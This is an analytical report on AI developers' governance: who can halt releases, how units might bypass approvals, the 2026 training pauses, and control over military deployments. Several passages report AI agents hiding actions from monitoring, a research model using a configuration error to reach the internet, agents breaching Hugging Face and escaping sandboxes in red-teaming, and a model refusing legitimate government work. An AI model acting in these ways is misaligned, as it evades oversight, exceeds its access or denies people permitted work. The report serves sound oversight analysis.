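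The chief executive and his staff make the day-to-day decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss him directly and must work through the directors it elects. Anthropic's safety policies guide the staff, but the company can rewrite them, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. The policies may also barely cover use inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts a dispute in which the critic Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism with a list of costly decisions, including the delay of Claude Mythos.

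### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI's business, which is also a public benefit corporation. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after long talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials oversee charities, and either could have sued to block the change.

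The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in a memorandum of understanding with California. Delaware published its own terms in a statement of no objection. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty to balance interests, which lets a director weigh a safety risk against lost sales.

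The conditions also let the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation rather than the company, require safeguards and stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may observe the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. No comparable power for Anthropic's trust appears in the main description of its share-offering document.

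However, the foundation's board chooses the committee's members, and when the agreement took effect, most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The conditions required at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, and allowed a year to comply. If the committee halted an important release, a foundation board made up mostly of the company's own directors could therefore oppose the decision and replace the committee's members.

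OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance, which lets them object or sue before a change takes effect. Neither official approves individual releases, and an attorney general who learns of a dangerous model after its launch can't undo the launch. OpenAI was still a public benefit corporation in November 2026, according to Boston 25 News. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that OpenAI has also taken steps to raise money from ordinary investors. Companies often adopt a new charter when they list on a stock market, so anyone relying on the 2025 terms would have to compare them with the new charter.

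### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Google, which Alphabet owns. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can hold back a model as long as his superiors at Google agree. Alphabet's annual proxy statement, which it sends to shareholders before they vote, shows that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes, but it does not describe who approves each model. Google gave DeepMind's internal safety councils their powers and could change those powers without asking a court or an outside trustee.

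Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. The directors could lawfully stop a release or dismiss him, but he could then vote them out.

Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. His rocket company, SpaceX, now owns xAI and sold shares to the public in June 2026. That offering concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. Its disclosures to investors now come mainly through SpaceX, which also reports on its rocket and satellite businesses.

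The table gives the answers for all five developers. Some are inferences from who appoints whom, because companies rarely publish a rule for overruling a halt.

| Developer | Who can order a halt | Who can overrule it | Who can dismiss the person who halts | What that person learns | Who can amend the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety committee, company board or chief executive | The board can overrule the chief executive; the foundation can replace committee members | The foundation for directors and committee members; the company board for the chief executive | The committee's chair gets the board's safety information | OpenAI's two boards, with notice to the attorneys general of major changes |
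| Anthropic | Chief executive or a board majority | A board majority can overrule the chief executive | The board for the chief executive; the trust or stockholders for most directors | Directors rely largely on management; the trust gets notice of some actions | The board for safety policy; founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Its chief executive or his superiors | Google's management or Alphabet's board | Google's management | Internal reports | Google |
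| Meta | Zuckerberg or the board | Zuckerberg, by replacing directors | The board for managers; Zuckerberg for directors | Internal reports | Meta, under Zuckerberg's control |
| xAI | Musk or managers he trusts | Musk | Musk | Internal reports | SpaceX, under Musk's control |

A founder with a majority of the votes can stop a release quickly, without persuading a trust or a committee. But if he wants the release to go ahead, nobody else inside the company can lawfully keep it halted. Any restraint that Meta or xAI claims therefore depends heavily on whether its founder continues to want it.

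### Why an uninformed committee approves

A right to halt a release may go unused because, as Aghion and Tirole argued, an uninformed superior tends to accept what a better-informed subordinate proposes. Safety committees are in much the same position. If one release in twenty has a serious flaw, a committee that blocks everything it doesn't understand will stop nineteen sound products for every bad one. Few committees would survive that, so a committee without its own information approves the releases put before it.

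In an invented example, a committee finds a serious flaw by its own efforts 10% of the time. The product team finds it 80% of the time, but tells the committee about only half of what it finds. If these chances are independent, the committee learns of the flaw with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46

Suppose a reviewer can stop any release, and each flawed release has one flaw. The development team finds 80% of the flaws and reports half of those to the reviewer, who independently detects 10% of all flaws. The reviewer will then stop only 46% of flawed releases. Doubling the reviewer's detection rate to 20% raises that share to 52%, while having the team report 90% of the flaws it finds raises it to about 75%. In this example, requiring staff to report flaws helps more than extra inspections, but the requirement works only if someone can catch a team that stays silent.

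Aghion and Tirole also found that close supervision has a cost. The subordinate learns about projects because he hopes to get his favourite approved, so he works until the expected gain from a little more effort equals its cost:

(1 − *E*)*b* = *h*′(*e*)

Here *E* is the chance that the superior is informed, *b* is what the subordinate's favourite project is worth to him, and *h*′(*e*) is his cost of slightly more effort. When *E* rises, the left side falls and the subordinate puts in less effort. A product team that expects a committee to decide everything may likewise investigate less, so a more active committee could get worse information from the team. A committee can protect itself by employing its own testers or having a right to raw results, neither of which depends on the team's hope of winning approval.

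Before Anthropic went public, it had to notify its trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops. That gave the trustees time to act through their directors. But an ordinary release need not involve a transfer, and the trustees would learn little about a model's test results from notice of its transfer.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

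On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed his ally Greg Brockman as chair, and Brockman resigned from the company. At that time a nonprofit board controlled the whole business, and investors had no vote on the board's members. The directors could lawfully dismiss Altman, choose a successor and refuse to take him back.

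Within five days of dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors had agreed to his return. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many stood to lose money because the dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares to investors, at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the staff letter.

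OpenAI's board gave way because the employees could leave and rebuild much of the company's work at Microsoft, leaving the directors in control of a company with few staff. No court or shareholder vote overruled the board. Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out this pressure because the subordinate in it can't leave and take the project with him. An AI developer's value lies largely in people who can do that, and a halt would often disappoint those same people.

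The board also handled the dismissal badly. It gave staff almost no evidence for its accusation, so they had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had never met. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She was a party to the dispute, but her account suggests that the board had formal authority over releases but learned of at least one only after it had happened.

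The episode is an imperfect test of a safety halt. According to OpenAI's summary of a 2024 review by the law firm WilmerHale, the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. The review found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Staff might have reacted differently to a halt backed by alarming test results. They might also have accepted a delay to one model more readily than the loss of their leader and an expected payout.

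OpenAI has changed much of its formal structure since then. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 alongside three new directors. In May the company set up the Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member, but he left it in September. The 2025 conditions made the committee's power to halt releases part of OpenAI's commitments to two state officials, who could take the company to court if it broke those commitments. None of these changes stops employees from resigning or investors from withholding new money.

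### Do trusts and foundations hold real power?

Defenders of trusts and foundations point out that ordinary investors can't override them by buying shares. Someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still have less than half of the general vote and could not choose the trust's directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter, by contrast, lets directors consider more than the price, which would also help directors who gave up revenue by holding back a model.

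The trust's position may also strengthen over time. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because the founders' special share will then lapse. According to The Standard, directors will serve staggered three-year terms from that point, so no one could quickly take over the whole board.

Critics doubt that the trust would use its power against management. A director elected by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled the seat by early October, loops observed. That left three directors from the trust and three from stockholders, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority by naming one person, but went about five months without doing so. It may have been searching carefully for a replacement, but a body ready to confront the chief executive at short notice would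 not want to leave him the deciding vote.

A different doubt is whether the trustees can judge if a model's safety tests are adequate. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026. His experience of making unpopular decisions under pressure is useful for a trustee, but it does not equip him to make that judgment, and thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees without technical staff of their own will depend on the company whose releases they are supposed to check.

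Financial commitments make any long halt more expensive. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could delay one model and still pay its bills, but it might not be able to if a halt lasted years. Even a short halt would hurt employees if the share price fell, since most can't sell the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days after the listing.

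The amendment rules matter most when insiders agree. If thezvi is right about the override, the rules protect the trust well against outside investors but poorly against founders and employees acting together. A similar alliance defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when staff sided with Altman and Brockman, two of the company's founders. In a dispute like that at Anthropic, staff could vote against the trust without having to threaten to resign.

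## Whether a developer can restrain its own units

A board's order to halt a release has to reach the people who run the model. They work in units such as a research group, a product team or a government sales office. Each unit has its own deadlines and often its own engineers. If a unit can put a model into use without anyone else's permission, the developer's formal authority over it depends on the unit's willingness to obey.

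### From proposal to launch

A release usually starts when a product team submits a proposal naming the model, the intended customers and the filters. Evaluators test what dangerous things the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Specialists write up the risks, and an executive decides whether to accept them. An engineer then uses a credential, such as a password or digital key, to load the model onto servers that customers can reach. After the launch, staff watch for misuse and faults. If something goes wrong, they can roll the release back, usually by sending users to an earlier version.

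Anthropic publishes much of its procedure. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, in-house experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger to what competitors' models already pose. The officer also reviews major contracts, so should see a government unit's largest deals.

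Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every launch. A public model needs its own published analysis if it is significantly more capable than the models Anthropic has already analysed. Anthropic decides which models meet that condition, and a unit that wants to launch quickly has reason to describe its new model as a modest upgrade.

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision. This wording allows a model to advance without the group's review.

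In August, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main security document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any of the company's most advanced training runs continues. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use, as "aspirational". Because OpenAI's rules have been changing, anyone judging whether a unit broke them needs the version in force when the unit acted.

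The table sets out a sound procedure and the ways around it.

| Step | What should happen | How a unit could proceed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The unit describes the model and its users | It calls a release a minor update or a test |
| Evaluation | Testers from outside the unit examine the version that will ship | It changes the model after the tests |
| Risk report | Specialists record the dangers and unsolved problems | It relies on a report about an older model |
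| Sign-off | Someone without a stake in the launch decides | Its own manager signs, or silence counts as consent |
| Technical permission | Servers refuse any model without a recorded approval | Its engineers hold credentials that skip the check |
| Monitoring | A separate team sees outputs and alerts | It runs the model on servers that nobody monitors |
| Rollback | A separate team can withdraw the model | It restarts the model from its own copy |

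Employees often use a model long before customers do, and outsiders see much less of that use. Under its own policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than the models it has already analysed. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and the rule does not stop employees from using the model in the meantime. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal deployment of a new model because of incidents during its use, and customers could not have noticed the deployment or the pause themselves.

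OpenAI has since added a technical permission step to its research, a system called Control Room, which it announced on 9 November, according to its *Safety* news page. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains how it works. Every research task has an identifier, and the software running the model requests permission from Control Room before it returns an answer. Control Room denies the request if someone has stopped the task. A task in which the model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety rationale. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it recovers. At launch, this setting covered only research on the most advanced models. OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside the system.

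OpenAI puts the time from a decision to a full stop at 35 seconds or less. Reaching the decision can take much longer. Under rules that OpenAI described in August, staff aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. They should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the model runs for about an hour after the concern surfaces. An automatic monitor can also signal Control Room to stop a task, which would avoid most of this delay. These figures all come from OpenAI and describe research, so they don't show how quickly the company could withdraw a product from a customer.

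### Testing a claim that a unit cannot be restrained

An executive who says "I can't control our defence unit" has usually given the unit too much independence, or could stop it but fears losing its revenue or its best people. An executive can truly lose control for a short time, for example if engineers have copied a model to servers that nobody else can reach, but this is rare.

The record of past objections to a unit's releases is a good place to start. If evaluators objected to ten releases in a year and executives delayed or changed eight of them, someone can restrain the unit. If all ten went out unchanged and on time, either the executives had good reasons to overrule the evaluators or the objections had no effect, and written reasons from the time would help show which. A record without any objections is harder to interpret, because the unit may be careful or may have learned which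 proposals to keep away from the evaluators.

An early test of GPT-4 in India shows how a partner can bypass an approval body. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but after the article appeared it confirmed that some Bing results came from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

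Microsoft's correction settled the main fact, since the company was admitting something it had denied days earlier. It left open Kokotajlo's further claim that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the test. Although Microsoft was a partner rather than one of OpenAI's units, its staff evidently could run the model without the board's approval.

Another test is whether the person who proposes a release also approves it. Under Anthropic's policy, two people decide, and neither has to belong to the unit proposing the release. But one of them is the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue, and the same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board then approves. The policy has become less specific about who checks the Risk Report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required comments from "separate internal reviewers",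 while version 3.4 requires only internal feedback. The reviewers may still be separate in practice, but outsiders can no longer tell from the policy.

A formal approval rule does little to restrain a unit if its engineers can launch a model without approval. An investigator should ask for a list of every account that can load a model, restore a deleted copy or turn off a monitor, including emergency accounts, and compare the list with the server logs. The safest arrangement requires two people to act together, one of them from outside the unit. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger controls once AI can automate top-level research, so that even a company's chief executive could not circumvent its internal usage rules. It does not promise to adopt these controls unilaterally.

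The monitors need testing too. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported in October 2026 that AI agents inside OpenAI could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A unit's engineers might also have been able to exploit such a flaw. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

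An unannounced stop drill tests all of this at once. Someone with the authority to halt a release orders the unit to stop a particular model. The drill should use a duplicate system that no hospital or soldier relies on. A witness from outside the unit records when the order went out, when the model produced its last output, and whether any other copy kept running. The unit then tries to restart the model without approval. The drill is unannounced because managers who knew about it could put their most cooperative engineers on duty and borrow credentials they normally lack.

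One successful drill is weak evidence about the next emergency. If ten drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Sixty straight successes would lower that ceiling to about 5%. These figures assume that drills resemble real halts, but nobody loses a bonus or a contract because of a drill.

An investigator should look at what happens to people who refuse a release. Suppose a safety team blocks a launch in March, and by June it has lost a third of its budget and its leader has moved to another job. The company may have cut every team that spring, so the investigator should compare the safety team with others of similar size. If only the safety team shrank, the next reviewer will probably be less willing to refuse, even though the right to do so is unchanged. The investigator should also check whether the manager who ignored the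 refusal was promoted, since staff will notice.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites OpenAI agents' July breach of the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking skills. According to Axios, Altman wrote on X that the company had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI also kept a major training run on hold.

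The pause did not cover OpenAI's other research or its work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Outsiders could confirm the announcement but could not see whether training had stopped. A supplier of computing power might have noticed a fall in demand, but only if OpenAI had left the machines idle. OpenAI said its new safeguards had come at "great cost" and would add about 20% to the computing needed for some of its training. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate does not include the cost of the delay.

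OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and inference means running a trained model.) OpenAI did not disclose the resumption until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its earlier announcement would have believed that the pause was still in force.

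OpenAI says that during the September pause it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and that they found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. After OpenAI reported it, Brotli's maintainers released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This outside evidence supports OpenAI's account of the security testing, but it doesn't show that training stopped, because a company can look for flaws and train models at the same time.

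Customers could see that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but they have only the company's word for why. On 18 November OpenAI said that it holds back models "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". As with Anthropic's early Claude, outsiders could not have told a safety reason from a commercial one. OpenAI later unveiled another Astra model, so it may have lost less revenue than if it had left a gap in its range.

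Anthropic took a different public position in August. On August 14 it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios. On August 31 it disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The statements are compatible, because a company can close some training environments and keep developing the model elsewhere. Any outside partners in the evaluations could confirm that they had stopped, but the only evidence of the training pause is Anthropic's own statement.

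Meta's evidence is thinner. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Checking such a delay requires a launch date the company set beforehand, and checking the reason for it requires internal records. The example also helped his argument, since a company that already delays risky models seems to need outside rules less.

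### What one halt shows about the next

If OpenAI's account of its August pause is true, its managers were able to halt that kind of training run. They may still be unable to stop a product team or a unit serving the military, because those groups may run their models on different servers under different credentials.

The pause is even weaker evidence of willingness. OpenAI's leaders stopped training after an embarrassing breach, when continuing would have brought criticism from customers and regulators. A harder test would come when the danger is visible only inside the company and both the unit and the chief executive want to go ahead. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety. The allegation is unproven, but OpenAI's announced pauses don't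 contradict it, because a company can stop in a few prominent cases and continue in the rest.

Outsiders need to know about the other cases to judge how often a developer restrains itself. Suppose two developers each face 20 situations a year in which they ought to halt, and one halts 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the situations are independent, the careful developer is almost certain to halt at least once, and the careless one has an 88% chance of doing so, so seeing one halt barely helps to tell them apart. Seeing 15 halts in 20 would clearly distinguish them, but that requires a list of all 20 situations, including those in which the developer decided to continue. None of the developers discussed here publishes such a list.

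### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

A developer can also say in advance when it will stop. Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a promise to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could greatly speed up AI research.

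Anthropic has promised to delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It has also promised to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

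In April Anthropic added that it may also pause in other circumstances, and in the current version it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic described this as mostly a clarification. A breach would be hard to show, since a company can strongly consider a pause and then decide against it.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, noted that the company had not lowered any existing protections.

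Critics object mainly to how Anthropic had described the old promise. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in which an Anthropic insider gave personal views defending the change, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said the policy was binding. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already addressed part of this criticism. It pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

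Anthropic's right to revise its rules answers the charge that it broke them. But that right does not help people who relied on what employees told them, and it confirms that the old promise never tied Anthropic's hands in Fearon's sense. The argument about competition is stronger, but it would justify abandoning almost any promise that put Anthropic at a disadvantage, including the new ones, whenever a rival seemed careless enough.

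A developer breaks a conditional promise only if the condition is met and it fails to act. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Anthropic builds a highly capable model in a given year, and a 10% chance that it would then have clear evidence of being well ahead. The promise that covers a clear lead would have a 5% chance of applying that year. In the other 95% of cases, a company that intended to keep the promise would behave the same way as one that intended to break it. Years without a breach would therefore be weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions.

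Testing the promise means testing the judgment about whether its condition has been met. Anthropic makes that judgment itself, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure about its competitors. Before a release, it could write down each decision and the evidence for it, and give the record to an outside reviewer. Decisions that the condition was not met matter most, because they allow a release to go ahead.

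The reviewer would also have to track the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic revised in April and again in July. In February the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July it was either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that plausibly came from automation. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define, which is believable, and the new version is not obviously weaker. But Anthropic could release a model that met only the February definition without breaking its current promise, and the reviewer would need both versions to see that the earlier one might have required a delay.

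## What a developer can still stop after a military customer has the model

A developer that decides to pause can keep an unreleased model on its own servers. Once a military customer has the model, the developer's ability to stop its use depends largely on who runs the computers that host it.

A developer can host the model as an ordinary online service that the customer sends requests to. It can also host the model in a classified cloud, a group of data centres cut off from the public internet and open only to people with security clearance. (On the Department of War's networks, Impact Level 6 holds information classified up to secret and Level 7 holds highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026).) Often a cloud host or defence contractor offers the developer's model to the military as part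 of its own product. Some customers receive a copy for an air-gapped system, such as the computers on a warship. A developer can also publish the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

| Delivery | Who can see prompts | Who can block a request | Who can update the model | Who can revoke access | Who can detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Customer and developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, from prompts and logs |
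| Developer-run service in a classified cloud | Customer, and the developer's cleared staff if the contract lets them | Developer, through its filters | Developer, usually after the customer's tests | Developer or cloud host | Cleared staff, from whatever the customer lets them see |
| Cloud host or contractor in between | Customer, and often the intermediary | Intermediary | Intermediary, with versions from the developer | Intermediary; the developer only by cutting off the intermediary | Intermediary; the developer only if someone tells it |
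| Copy on an air-gapped system | Customer | Customer | Customer, with versions from the developer | Customer | Customer |
| Openly published weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once others have copies | Whoever runs the copy; others only through leaks or visible effects |

A contract can change these usual positions. A developer that runs its own service may promise not to read prompts, in which case it can still cut off a customer but has little idea when to do so. An intermediary may add filters without the developer's knowledge. Under a White House budget office memo, a vendor that sells a federal agency a model it did not build may have to disclose such additions, but the memo does not apply to national security systems, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) notes.

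One customer can also use several kinds of delivery at once. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that a version of ChatGPT would run on the Department's own AI platform. Almost three weeks later, the company agreed to supply classified networks as well. A claim about OpenAI's controls in the classified cloud may not hold for GenAI.mil.

### Controls before delivery, after delivery and on paper

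A developer has most control before it delivers anything. It can decline the work. Tom's Hardware reported that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. A developer can also choose which version of the model to supply and train it to refuse certain requests. Trained refusals are the only technical control that stays with the model once it is installed on a ship. But a customer that holds the weights can retrain the model to comply, and a patient user can often get around refusals by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces.

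Refusals also block legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. A military customer may therefore have a good reason to ask for fewer refusals.

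The Department of War asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that the government released in a freedom-of-information lawsuit and that Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI says that this was the Department's draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Department agrees. But the lawsuit sought only final contracts, none of the released documents is marked as a draft, and a government lawyer confirmed that the amendment containing the request was the signed version, then retracted this hours later. A separate document dated 6 February shows that both sides signed some expanded version of that amendment. Only the full text of the expanded version would settle whether OpenAI agreed to the clause.

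After delivery, a developer that runs the service can filter requests, replace the model or revoke access. A usage policy and a right to terminate the contract are legal controls, which don't by themselves prevent the customer from using the model. If a developer terminates a navy's contract while the model is on a ship's air-gapped network, the navy may be in breach every time it uses the model, but the model still works. The developer can sue or withhold the next version.

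### Microsoft, Google and the Israeli government

A cloud host can cut off services to a military customer, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025. On 6 August, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on alleged surveillance by Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency. Microsoft could not observe the alleged surveillance directly, but it ran the servers, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled the storage and AI subscriptions involved.

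By then the unit had had seven weeks' notice. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could stop the unit from using its servers, but this could not end the surveillance.

Google had less freedom to act under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. A confidential report that Google prepared before signing, described by The Intercept in May 2025, warned that the company would see very little of how Israel used the service and could not restrict what government bodies, including the Ministry of Defense, moved onto it. Outside consultants had advised Google to withhold its machine-learning tools, a control it could have applied before delivery.

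In October 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported, partly from leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending service even if Israel breaks their terms of use. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence work. If the documents are accurate, Google presumably has the technical means to switch off an account but gave up the right to use them. This would be chosen inability, and Google's own staff had warned it beforehand. Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and sources told The Guardian that its refusal of some Israeli demands had hurt its bid, so a company that insists on the right to stop a customer may lose the contract.

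### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI announced its classified agreement on 28 February 2026, a day after reaching it, and claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one of its kind, including Anthropic's. OpenAI delivers its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those inside drones). Its safety measures include classifiers, programs that flag suspect requests and outputs, and OpenAI can update these itself. OpenAI engineers with security clearance help the military use the system. The company says that cleared safety researchers are also "in the loop", but it does not say whether they can block a request.

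Some of this has support outside the company's own post. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an amended contract dated 27 February under which OpenAI engineers can work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted everything under the heading, so it is unclear whether OpenAI gained a right to read logs or the Department gained a right to supervise OpenAI.

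OpenAI published three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract is narrower than the red line on weapons. Its published clause forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons (Warren (2026)). The main restriction is the Department's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and which the Department can rewrite.

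OpenAI replies that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because a sentence about testing weapons cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control gives no date. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that contracts do not usually freeze the law at signing and that nobody is likely to enforce this one as if it did. Unpublished parts of the contract might settle the question.

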